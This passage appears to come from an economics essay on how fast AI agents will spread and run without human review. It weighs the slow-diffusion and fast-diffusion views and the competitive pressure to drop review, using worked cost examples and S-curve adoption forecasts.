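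These rates also come from users who are unusually well placed to benefit from agents. OpenAI's researchers understand the agents, choose which tasks to give them and spend heavily on them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest users' spending at up to $23,000 a day and quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

But reliability is improving fast. The success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks was only 23 percent in March. If its log-odds kept rising at the same pace, it would reach 95 percent around mid-2028. Researchers will probably hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured rate.

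### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that AI will spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat progress in AI models, the development of useful products, and adoption as separate processes. They expect adoption to go only as fast as people and organizations can adapt, as it did with electricity, because firms have to change jobs, procedures and rules before they gain much from a new capability.

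They expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that the American medical software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One signal it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Faster computers would not have revealed this, because someone had to try the tool on patients and wait for the outcomes.

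Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to want control over AI for commercial reasons, since a system that makes costly mistakes is a bad product. They predict that supervising AI will become a growing part of many people's jobs. On their view, AI could be in use everywhere while human review remained common for decades.

Much of the evidence fits a slow spread. Most firms using AI have changed nothing else, older factories lost productivity when they adopted it (possibly the initial dip of a J-curve), and Waymo went back to human supervision on freeways. But most of this evidence is about today's systems, which still fail often. It shows that firms are cautious with unreliable AI, which both sides would expect, and it doesn't tell us what they will do with AI that rarely fails.

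### The case for fast diffusion

The opposing argument is that AI can do much of the work needed to introduce it. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI might do what skilled workers did in earlier transitions, which was to figure out how to use the new technology in each workplace. Factory owners in 1900, by contrast, needed engineers to redesign their plants around electric motors.

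Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes this further in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company like a new employee, reads its documents, uses its existing software and needs no special integration. Firms might then skip the slow work of fitting weaker systems into their procedures. If so, today's light use would be a poor predictor of how fast AI spreads later, because firms would be waiting for a product not yet on sale, as farmers who grew row crops waited for a suitable tractor.

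Two software projects from 2026 offer a partial test. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner recounts how he moved Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. One engineer supervising Claude finished the job in 11 days. GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code. This took about three and a half months and $120,000 of AI use, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). One engineer did most of the work with support from a team, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. By that estimate, the project went three to seven times as fast.

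These changes shorten one of the delays that slowed earlier technologies. Firms keep old software for the reason Salter gave for keeping old machines, and cheaper rewriting makes the software worth replacing sooner. A bank that keeps its records in a forty-year-old program might now modernize it in months.

Both projects were well suited to AI, though, because the old program defines exactly what the new one should do, and automatic tests can compare the two thousands of times a day. An insurer that wants AI to settle claims has no finished version to copy, and may not learn for a year that it has been paying the wrong people. The engineers were also experts in the programs they were replacing. The rewrites are good evidence that AI speeds up delegated work, but they are not examples of autonomous operation, because the engineers supervised the work.

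The gain for a whole organization depends on how much of the delay comes from programming. Suppose that introducing an AI system takes 24 months, with 12 spent on software and 12 on training staff, agreeing on new responsibilities and running trials. If AI makes writing the software ten times as fast, the project still takes 13.2 months. To get below six months, the firm would also have to shorten the other steps. AI could help with training, but a trial that needs a year of results would still take a year.

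### Competitive pressure

Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition could lead firms to remove people even if they would rather keep them. They also argue that economies and governments have served human interests partly because they needed human work. As AI becomes cheaper and more capable, a company that insists on human decisions will have higher costs and react more slowly than its rivals. Each company can then hand over a little more control for sensible reasons, without anyone choosing the overall result. Governments that compete with one another face a similar temptation.

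As AI gets cheaper, review makes up a larger share of the cost of a reviewed result. In the earlier example, a check costs $15. If the computing also costs $15, a reviewed result costs $30 and an unreviewed one $15, leaving aside the cost of mistakes. If computing falls to $1, a reviewed result costs $16 and an unreviewed one $1. Review also limits output, since a person who needs 15 minutes for each result can approve only four an hour, however many the AI produces.

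Mistakes limit the pressure to drop review. Suppose a mistake discovered late costs $200. With computing at $1 and a failure rate of 10 percent, an unreviewed result costs $21 on average, which is more than a reviewed one. At a failure rate of 5 percent, it costs $11, which is less than a reviewed one. Competition therefore rewards firms for dropping review at about the point where it stops paying for itself, provided that they bear the cost of their own mistakes. If half of the $200 falls on customers or bystanders, an unreviewed result costs the firm only $11 even at a 10 percent failure rate, so the firm will stop checking too early. Liability law and regulation can change this, so the outcome depends on them as well as on the speed of the technology.

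Kulveit and co-authors are persuasive about the direction of the pressure, but they do not show how fast it would work. The evolutionary models showed that selection through firms' growth alone is slow, so fast spread would depend mostly on rivals copying a firm that had stopped checking its AI's work. Rivals could copy that decision within days, much faster than they could build a factory, but they might also wait to see whether the first firm regretted it.

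### Which delays could shrink

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows for faster programming and better products, but they expect the delays in changing organizations, proving safety and deciding who is responsible for mistakes to persist, because these depend on people and on events in the world. Korinek's observation implies that AI will become easier to learn to use and to fit into existing software. Aschenbrenner expects most of the reorganization to become unnecessary, at least for work done on a computer. Kulveit and co-authors expect competition to wear down the reluctance of managers and officials, including their reluctance to stop reviewing AI's work.

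The main disagreement is about how much checking and reorganization a capable AI system would still need. The answer probably depends on the kind of work. A firm can test code in minutes and undo a bad change, so little delay remains after an AI system quickly rewrites a program. In medicine, lending or driving, evidence about rare mistakes takes time to collect however capable the system is. If serious accidents happen once in a million trips, a company needs about three million trips without one to be 95 percent confident that its own rate is no higher. A large fleet shortens that wait, and simulation may too, but only if it includes the situations that cause real accidents.

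### Forecasts with assumed curves

Several published forecasts estimate when work will be automated by assuming that adoption follows an S-curve. In *A Future That Works* (2017), the McKinsey Global Institute estimated when machines would be able to perform each kind of work activity, when they would become cheaper than people, and how long adoption would then take. It based the adoption time on earlier technologies that had taken between about eight and 28 years to approach full adoption. It concluded that half of the work activities people did at the time could be automated by 2055, or up to 20 years earlier or later. In *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* (2023), it moved the midpoint of that range to 2045, mainly because it had raised its estimates of what the technology could do.

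The wide range reflects real uncertainty, but it depends as much on which earlier technologies were chosen for comparison as on anything known about AI. The comparison omits technologies that stalled, and it mixes curves of first use with curves of much deeper use.

In Esposito and Zhang's simulation, a sudden gain in AI efficiency cuts the hours that firms hire by 4.6 percent, but the same gain spread over seven years cuts them by only a quarter of a percent. They chose seven years to match the spread of AI use so far. If firms use AI for years and then stop reviewing its work over a few months, the 4.6 percent estimate could be more accurate.

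A simple calculation shows the same problem for autonomous operation. Suppose AI now does 1 percent of some kind of work without review and could eventually do all of it, though nobody has measured either figure. The table applies three slopes from other histories of diffusion.

| Slope taken from | Slope | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | 1.02 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
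| AI use by US firms, 2025–26 | 0.50 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 14 |
| Electric motors in US factories | 0.14 | 17 | 32 | 48 |

If the starting share is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the dates in the middle row come almost five years later. All three curves look nearly the same at first. Starting from 1 percent, the share after one year would be between 1.2 and 2.7 percent, a difference that a survey with the Census's response rate might not detect. Better data would help more than a better formula. The Census could ask firms that use AI what share of the AI's output takes effect before anyone looks at it, and repeat the question with the same wording for several years.
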